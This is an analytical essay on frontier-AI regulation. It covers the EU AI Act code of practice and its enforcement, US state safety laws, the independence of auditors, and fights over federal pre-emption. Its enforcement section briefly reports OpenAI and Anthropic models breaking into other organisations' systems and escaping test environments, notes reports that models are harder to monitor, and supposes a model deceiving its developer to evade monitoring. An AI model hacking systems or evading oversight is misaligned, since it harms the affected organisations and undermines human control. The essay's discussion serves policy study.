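When the company prepares a new model, it must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks and define tiers for each one, usually based on what the model can do. In biology, a low tier might cover a model that explains textbook material, and a higher one a model that can guide someone with basic training through the steps that experts find hard. The company must include at least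 one tier that its models haven't reached, so that it plans safeguards before it needs them. It also decides in advance which risks it will accept. If a risk is unacceptable, the company must not release the model until it has reduced that risk.

Like ISO/IEC 42001, the code sets no maximum level of risk. But when a signatory releases a model, it has to justify its own risk limits and test results in a report to the AI Office, which can question them. A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 has to satisfy only an auditor it pays.

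The company must also have independent outside evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. The second exception is understandable because few organisations can do this work, but it gives a company that dislikes outside testing little reason to help the field grow.

Deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model, ten for a death, and 15 for most other serious harm.

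Finally, the company must make particular people responsible for its systemic risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the owners, and giving assurance that the arrangements work. An executive who approves a release therefore shouldn't be the only person who checks whether it is safe. The people in these roles must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The company must also promote a healthy risk culture, which will be much harder for the AI Office to verify.

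*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) observes that relatively little of the Act addresses malicious misuse of AI agents, while the code requires extensive precautions against it. The paper also warns that the Act leaves companies discretion that could weaken the constraints on agents.

### What changed between the drafts

The AI Office published the drafts of the code, so outsiders can see what changed, as they can't with JTC 21's confidential papers.

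The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that signatories would have to assess. Google and Microsoft argued, in identical wording, that assessing "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should be optional, according to confidential lobby papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. The chairs made it optional in the third draft. A company would have to assess such a risk only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, objected that companies would decide for themselves what was foreseeable.

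This is fairly good evidence of influence, but the chairs also had a legal reason for the change. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a much weaker model can discriminate against job applicants too. Discrimination isn't one of the four risks companies always have to assess under the final code, but they can't ignore it completely, because they must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks.

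The first draft also treated the use of models to automate AI research as a separate systemic risk, but the final code mentions it only as a capability that can contribute to other risks. This was probably a more important loss for people who fear self-improving AI. The Commission returned to the subject in October 2026, when it called its expert panel to a special meeting on loss of control and recursive self-improvement, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

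Companies were less successful on outside evaluation. Meta, Google and Microsoft complained that the code went beyond the Act, and on this point they were right. The Act requires companies to evaluate their models, but its preamble lets them test internally. The third draft required an independent outside assessment before release unless the model was sufficiently safe, and the final code kept this requirement, with the exceptions described above.

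ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the AI Act itself. If the Commission enforces the Act this way and the courts agree, the voluntary code's testing requirement will in effect bind even companies that never accepted it.

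Industry fought hardest over copyright. A non-profit participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the pushback on outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" the pushback on copyright. The earlier drafts called for companies to carry out copyright checks on datasets they obtained from others, while the third called for "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". The dispute may have helped safety advocates, because companies could credibly call only so many objections decisive, and copyright affected the data that all their models depended on.

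### The dispute over provider workshops

Corporate Europe Observatory says model providers had privileged access to the people writing the code. The AI Office invited them to dedicated workshops with the chairs. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported invitation list.

The other 350 or so organisations took part in working groups and crowded online plenaries. They submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. They couldn't unmute themselves or write comments during the meetings, so they reacted with emojis. Civil society groups didn't get their own workshop until after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

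Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that other participants never received minutes of the provider workshops, although the AI Office had promised them. This may have mattered more than the number of workshops. For example, if a company told the chairs that a safety test would delay each release by six months, an academic who had run the test in three weeks would have had no chance to correct it.

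The AI Office also hired three consultancies to organise meetings and handle comments. Sources said the consultancies reviewed or summarised written contributions for the drafters. All three had commercial ties to model providers. Wavestone, the lead contractor, had helped Microsoft market its Copilot assistant in France. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, said such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest but could be a political problem.

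The Commission and the AI Office hadn't answered the two groups' questions when the groups published their findings. Their approach is partly defensible under the Act, which lets the AI Office invite all providers of general-purpose models to help draw up a code and gives civil society and academics only a supporting role. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Office included civil society without having to. Google made the opposite complaint, that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers.

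Separate workshops are easy to justify, because the chairs had to learn what companies could do in practice, and companies might not discuss their security in front of 400 organisations. These reasons don't justify withholding the minutes, since the AI Office could have removed the confidential parts.

### Who signed

The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, along with many smaller firms. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

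Meta's chief lobbyist said during the drafting that the company wouldn't sign without significant changes. The chairs made some of the changes that companies wanted. Meta still refused to sign, arguing that the rules stifle innovation, according to CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect*.

Meta still has to obey the Act. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects providers either to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". His firm represents model providers in the EU, so he has seen this supervision from the companies' side. If he is right, the code has become the benchmark even for companies that rejected it, and they gain little by refusing to sign.

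### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order a company to reduce a risk and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

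The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The 7% figure given in some news reports applies to practices that the Act bans outright, such as social scoring (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Losing access to the EU market might well be a bigger threat to a leading developer than a fine.

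The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Some developers of the most advanced models had to describe how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. The law requires companies to answer. If one doesn't, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it.

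The Commission didn't name the recipients at first. In October Virkkunen said they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms (Inside IT, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*, 2026). The Commission can question a Chinese company that never signed the code, which no voluntary arrangement would have allowed.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The requests followed incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies told the Commission about the incidents before they became public. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the companies also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent binding requests.

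Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, which is why Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the case the rules' first enforcement test. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and the models were being tested when they escaped. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

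The Commission's interpretation makes sense as policy, because a break-in does the same damage whether or not the model is on sale. Its legal basis is less certain, because the exemption depends on whether the company has put the model on the market, not on where the model ends up. But the Act also requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10^25 threshold. This can happen before release, so legislators clearly meant some duties to start early. One of the two OpenAI models was the company's flagship, Sol (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If OpenAI was already selling Sol, it will be harder for the company to argue that the exemption applies, though it could say that it was testing a different version.

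On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions, this time about the incidents. It asked how many there had been, which ones affected the EU and how the companies had since changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen told ECO and other journalists that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she said the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

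She added that the AI Office was still analysing the answers to its first requests and that investigations were possible. No fine, order or finding against either company had become public by early December 2026. The public steps had all been requests for information, although some news reports called the case an investigation.

### How much power the companies had

The code combines state control with voluntary participation. The Commission chose the chairs, approved the text and can punish companies that break the underlying law. But companies could refuse to sign, which gave them influence even over chairs who disagreed with them. One civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" if the companies didn't sign, and that the drafters would therefore concede enough to get their signatures.

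This threat works best in a concentrated industry. A regulator can ignore one refusal if a code covers 500 companies. But if only six companies built the most capable models and three of them refused, the AI Office would have to judge three different methods of compliance that the companies had devised themselves. The unit doing this work had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began. The Act allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by August 2025, but, as with common specifications, it would have needed enough experts to write them.

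Meta refused to sign the code, but the other leading Western developers signed at least the safety chapter, and Meta remained subject to the Act. This suggests that a refusal did less harm than the chairs may have feared. Future drafters could probably concede less, provided that companies believe the regulator will examine non-signatories more closely.

For safety advocates, the code was a much better use of scarce experts than a standards committee would have been. A few people with the right knowledge drafted it over nine months, and they kept catastrophic risks and outside evaluation in the text despite industry complaints. Four of the drafting groups' chairs and co-chairs, including Bengio and Anderljung, now sit on the 60-member Scientific Panel that advises the AI Office. But advocates couldn't have arranged this by themselves, because the AI Office chose the chairs and a less sympathetic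 office could have chosen different ones.

Enforcement is the weaker part so far, because the AI Office depends on the companies for most of what it knows. In November 2026, three non-profits, several researchers and members of the European Parliament asked EU leaders to enforce the Act and the code in full, up to and including fines and removal from the market. Their open letter, summarised by Uuk, points out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify them. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes an AI Office tool that lets people who work with providers report violations securely, which is a small step in this direction. The Office can also demand access to the models and test them itself, but it will need more staff to do this regularly.

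## American state laws and private auditors

American states have passed statutes for the same companies that the EU's AI Office supervises, without waiting for a standards committee or negotiating a code. They have also begun using private auditors to check what those companies declare. Illinois will require frontier developers to hire an auditor every year. California has written rules for auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire one.

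### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a company would have had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. The company could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or help cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

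If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a model that took $300 million of computing power to train, the maximum penalties would have been $30 million and $90 million.

The AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill, as did Elon Musk. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments and, after getting some of them, told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that rules for only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. This criticism is reasonable,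 but the frontier law he signed a year later kept the same computing threshold.

### Three laws from one template

Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), also by Wiener, on 29 September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to comply with it, but it doesn't forbid a company to release a dangerous model. An earlier draft would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while trade associations such as the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code or a testing agreement with the federal government.

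New York's RAISE Act changed similarly. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators rewrite it to resemble California's law. The rewrite removed the ban and cut the penalties by 90%. OpenAI and Anthropic then expressed support, though both also wanted a federal law. A political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had meanwhile said it would campaign against Alex Bores, who wrote the bill, in his run for Congress.

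Illinois was the third state to adopt what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the same core template. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), SB 315 was a placeholder until its sponsor filed the first amendment on 11 May 2026. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 ten days later, and the House passed it 110 to 0 the week after. The Republican leaders of both chambers were among the sponsors. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. According to the Springfield Business Journal, he said that Congress and the president should pass something similar but that many of them were "captive to special interests".

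| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| Bans release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes |
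| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI uses the term "reverse federalism" for states passing nearly identical laws until these amount to a national standard. The companies' support seems to depend a good deal on what a bill requires. OpenAI fought SB 1047, which could have kept a model off the market, and accepted laws that mostly require companies to publish their plans and follow them. But the companies have also backed a requirement that goes beyond what they already do, since the Illinois audit is a new burden.

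### Whom the laws bind, and how tightly

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The heavier duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A start-up that had raised $5 billion and trained a very capable model but sold nothing would have to report incidents and publish basic facts about the model at release. It wouldn't need a safety framework or an auditor.

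A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using a model inside the company. The company must also send the state's emergency management agency a summary of its internal-use assessments, normally every three months. This reporting requirement is one of the law's better features, because a company may use its most capable model for months before anyone outside sees it.

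A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert help with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Losing control of a model or having one stolen counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-ins that led the European Commission to question OpenAI and Anthropic would probably not qualify, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. They might qualify if a model had deceived its developer to get around monitoring and thereby increased catastrophic risk.

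A first penalty in Illinois would be at most 0.2% of revenue for a developer with the minimum revenue of $500 million, and negligible for the largest companies, while the EU can fine a company 3% of its turnover. Carahsoft, a supplier of government software, notes that only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law. People harmed by a model can't sue under it, and Wilson Sonsini says the same is true in New York. California lets employees sue if they face retaliation for reporting a danger. This could matter more than the fines, because employees often know about a problem long before a prosecutor does.

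### What an Illinois auditor will check

SB 315 is the only AI law in the United States that requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper (2026). From January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire a competent third party to conduct an audit every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result.

The auditor is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. To protect its secrets, the company can require the auditor to read these materials on company premises and can forbid note-taking. The auditor then writes a signed report that assesses whether the company has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations, and evaluates the company's internal controls. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.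 The attorney general and the emergency agency also get the redacted copy. The company initially decides what to redact, so a regulator investigating a suspected cover-up would start with the company's edited version.

Like an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, this audit doesn't judge the limits a company sets for itself. If a company's framework allows the release of a model that gives useful answers to fewer than 20% of a set of questions about making pathogens, the auditor can establish that staff ran the test properly and that the model scored 17%, but doesn't judge whether 20% is an appropriate limit. The auditor could catch a company that skipped the test or published a false result. The law also prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

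The law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Financial auditors have detailed rules on what to check and how, but frontier AI auditors have few such rules.

### Regulatory markets

Some advocates want private organisations to do more than check compliance. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the most developed version of this idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their proposal, the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every company in the industry must buy the services of one of these regulators but can choose which and can switch. The regulator writes the detailed requirements and inspects its clients. The government monitors the results and can withdraw the licence of a regulator that fails.

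For self-driving cars, a government might set a maximum number of serious crashes per million miles. One private regulator could require a particular kind of sensor, while another might monitor data from every car and order a company to stop driving in snow. If the second method achieved the same safety at half the price, companies would switch to it. A regulator whose clients crashed too often would lose its licence. Governments wouldn't need to hire hundreds of AI experts at market salaries, and companies could pay for regulation that adapts as fast as their products. Companies couldn't opt out of the scheme, as they can with a voluntary standard.

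Private regulators compete for business from the companies they regulate, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Hadfield and Clark recognise this, and rely on the government to catch regulators whose clients have bad outcomes. That can work for car crashes, which happen often enough to be counted, but it is much harder for catastrophic risks. If no AI model has helped start a pandemic, a strict private regulator and a careless one have the same record, and companies will prefer the careless one because it is cheaper. The government would have to judge regulators by tests and near misses, and to do that it would need many of the experts the scheme was meant to spare it from hiring.

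### How SB 813 lost its legal protection

California's SB 813, introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney in February 2025, began as a voluntary version of this idea. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names the sponsor as Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification. Private organisations would have certified AI systems for developers who chose to seek certification. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes a legal presumption that could protect those developers if they were sued over a certified model. This would have been a much stronger safe harbour than the one Texas ties to the NIST framework, because it applied to lawsuits over actual harm.

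The offer of legal protection was supposed to give companies a reason to volunteer, but it also meant that an injured person could lose in court because a body paid by the defendant had approved the product. In February 2026, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) proposed a similar bargain. It would have freed developers from liability for critical harms they hadn't caused intentionally or recklessly, as long as they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The protection would have extended to ordinary negligence and required no private certificate.

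By January 2026 McNerney's bill had changed to propose a state AI Standards and Safety Commission that would designate "independent verification organizations". Later amendments removed the commission too. The Senate approved the final text 37 to 0 on 30 August, and Newsom signed it on 9 September.

The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to decide how auditors can apply for designation and what criteria they must meet. The agency must consider auditors' expertise, methods and independence, and consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing an auditor, for example over a conflict of interest. The law sets no date for designating the first auditor.

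Designated auditors must report every year on their methods, governance and funding, but they don't have to publish what they found at any company. The law doesn't require developers to hire an auditor, and failing to meet one of the standards doesn't by itself make a company liable. The agency must also state that publishing criteria doesn't mean it endorses any AI system.

Only one sentence of the legal protection remains. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, an audit under one of these standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Suppose an AI agent deletes a hospital's patient records and the hospital sues the developer. If the developer's certificate had created a presumption of reasonable care, the hospital would first have had to rebut it. Under the signed law, the developer can show the jury that it had an audit, the hospital can reply that the auditor never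 tested for this failure, and the jury decides how much weight to give the audit. The sentence adds little to existing law, because courts already treat compliance with a good standard in roughly this way.

In a statement on the signing, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office called SB 813 the first law of its kind in the nation and described its framework as voluntary and flexible. Removing the presumption was probably right while nobody knew whether the auditors would be any good, but it also removed companies' main reason to hire one.

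### The registry in AB 1405

On the same day, Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that the same state agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or carry out "covered" AI audits, SB 813's term for audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor and refer the case to the attorney general.

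AB 1405 doesn't require companies to have audits either. Auditors have to provide information about themselves and pay a fee, so the registry is closer to a directory with rules of conduct than to a licensing system. They can't seek a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if a financial or other relationship would be likely to impair their independence. Earlier versions also banned auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The summary of the enacted law contains neither ban, so an auditor could apparently apply for a job at a company as soon as the audit is finished.

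In 2025, the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed Oakland Privacy and Transparency Coalition.ai as supporters of the bill, and industry associations including TechCA as opponents. At a hearing summarised by Citizen Portal, a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because there were no objective standards for judging AI auditors, and warned that a registry without them would "breed distrust". The Chamber had an interest in delay, but the lack of standards was a real problem, because a registration number can make an incompetent auditor look official.

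Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that she expects more audit rules and has been calling 2027 "the year of the AI audit". Virginia has ordered a study of whether independent verification would work there, according to DLA Piper.

### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

In both Illinois and California, the company can choose and pay its auditor. The laws ban fees that depend on the result, which is meant to protect the auditor's judgement. But the auditor knows from the start that a company unhappy with this year's report can hire somebody else next year.

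The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the western Indian state of Gujarat, which required its most polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help, and published the results as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

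The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to a new auditing system for two years. In the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Independent engineers revisited some of the plants to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

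Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, tiny particles that damage the lungs. The engineers' measurements put the true figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a pollution reading met the standard. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were more honest where the plant wasn't paying them, so a few dishonest auditors or bad equipment are unlikely to explain the original results.

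The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut theirs the most. So better audits changed what companies did, presumably because they expected the regulator to act on an honest report.

The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements. The comparison with AI auditing is also imperfect. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions and compare the result with a legal limit, but an AI auditor often has to judge whether a company's tests were good enough, which leaves more room to be generous without lying. However, the Illinois reports will be partly public, and journalists will read them more closely than anyone read the pollution audits.

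### Remedies for a market with very few clients

In Gujarat, an auditor that annoyed one plant could find work at one of hundreds of others, but probably fewer than a dozen companies meet both Illinois thresholds. If six developers shared three specialist auditors, with two clients each, an auditor that lost one client would lose half of its frontier business, and the other client would have seen why. The auditor's staff may also hope to work for one of the six developers, since few other employers pay as well for the same skills.

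Central payment would be the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy. Large developers will already have to pay Illinois a fee with their yearly disclosure statement, so the state could collect the cost of the audit in the same way and hire the auditor itself. It could appoint each auditor to a company for a fixed, nonrenewable term, perhaps three years, so that the auditor would have no next contract to protect. Companies would object to sharing their most valuable secrets with an auditor they hadn't chosen, but the law already lets them impose strict security conditions.

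Rechecking one audit in five would be reasonable with hundreds of factories, but with the six developers, a state would review only about one a year. It would do better to have a second team repeat a few important tests at every company. A longer ban on moving between jobs at an auditor and its client, like the one dropped from AB 1405, would help reduce conflicts of interest, but it might also discourage the few qualified people from becoming auditors.

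Auditors could also find more clients besides frontier AI developers. SB 813 covers AI systems of every kind, so an auditor might earn most of its income from banks and hospitals and could afford to lose a frontier developer's business. But checking a bank's loan software teaches an auditor little about whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Utah lawmakers are considering mandatory audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their auditors. Doug Fiefia, the Republican legislator who described this work, said they wanted to do it without expanding government. That may be difficult, because the reforms in Gujarat worked by giving a public body a larger role.

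### The federal version

A bill in Congress comes closer to Hadfield and Clark's proposal than any state law does. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes a yearly compliance audit for large developers, much like the one in Illinois. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department.

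The verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate, not only whether the company followed its own plan. If the verifier decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, initially for up to 45 days, a power with no counterpart in any American state. Disobeying a suspension would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day.

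The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is very loose. A company that believes its model will cure cancer could accept a fairly high chance of disaster and still claim to meet the standard, and the verifier would have no agreed way to prove the company wrong.

The bill text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) still has developers hire and pay their own compliance auditors, and again bans fees that depend on the result. Congress's audit agency would report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the AI industry. However, companies might have relied on compromised verifiers for a year or more before a report found the problem.

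### Attempts to override state law

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covers: transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and incident reporting. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. Much of the AI industry has wanted federal law to override state law in this way, known as pre-emption, since states began regulating.

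The argument for pre-emption is that companies operate nationally and shouldn't have to follow 50 sets of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told the panel Keith covered that inconsistent rules are particularly expensive for small businesses. CCIA has estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that most of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA, on its own assumptions, expects from faster AI adoption. The argument is weaker for frontier safety than for other AI rules, because the three state laws are nearly identical and exempt small businesses from their main duties.

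Congress came closest to a general ban on state AI laws in 2025, when a budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on them. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. That December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comment on a statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules and are therefore void. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's reply that neither the president nor the Commission has the authority to void state AI laws.

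No court had settled the matter by the end of November, but pressure from Washington was sometimes enough to stop a bill. Fiefia's bill in Utah, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, cleared a House committee without opposition. In February 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it failed in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Voters didn't seem to hold this against Fiefia, who beat a sitting senator in the June Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote.

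Many Republicans dislike pre-emption too. When Obernolte circulated an earlier draft with a three-year ban on state rules for AI development, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, calling federal pre-emption a "non-starter".

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections and will take control in January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with "floor" pre-emption, which would override only state laws weaker than the federal standard. The revision would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes.

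A federal floor would protect the Illinois audit if someone could determine which law was stricter. If Congress required weaker audits but faster incident reports than Illinois, companies could dispute in court which law was stricter. SB 315 partly addresses this problem by letting a company comply through a federal law only if that law's audit and reporting requirements are equivalent or stricter.

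The revised bill still has to become law. The Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to end debate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. On 1 December Fiefia said he wasn't confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months, and EPIC's director, Alan Butler, didn't expect a bill to be signed in that time. Schruers thought Congress would do something but doubted that it would be comprehensive. If they are right, the New York and Illinois laws will take effect in January 2027 with no federal statute to displace them.

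## Professional associations and organised employees

State laws on frontier AI place their duties on companies, but companies depend on engineers to build and release their models. If enough engineers refused to do something they thought dangerous, their employer might struggle to replace them. Engineers might refuse with the backing of their profession, or organise as employees without it. Professions have had little power over AI companies so far, and rather less than employees have had.

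### Why AI engineers have no licence to lose

A court can disbar a lawyer who fabricates evidence, and a medical board can revoke the licence of a surgeon who operates while drunk. Critics often accuse medical boards of leniency, but doctors still risk losing their careers.

Anyone may train AI models without a licence. If the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computing professionals, expelled an engineer for helping to release a dangerous model, the engineer could therefore keep doing the same job.

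Computing had a chance to become a licensed profession. Since 1937, Texas has required anyone who uses "engineer" as a professional title to hold a licence, and in June 1998 its engineering board added software engineering to its list of specialisms, according to Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The board asked ACM and the IEEE Computer Society to help decide what a licensing exam should test. In May 1999 ACM's council voted to oppose licensing, and ACM stopped working on the exam. In June 2000 ACM also left its joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because it thought the committee had become too closely tied to licensing.

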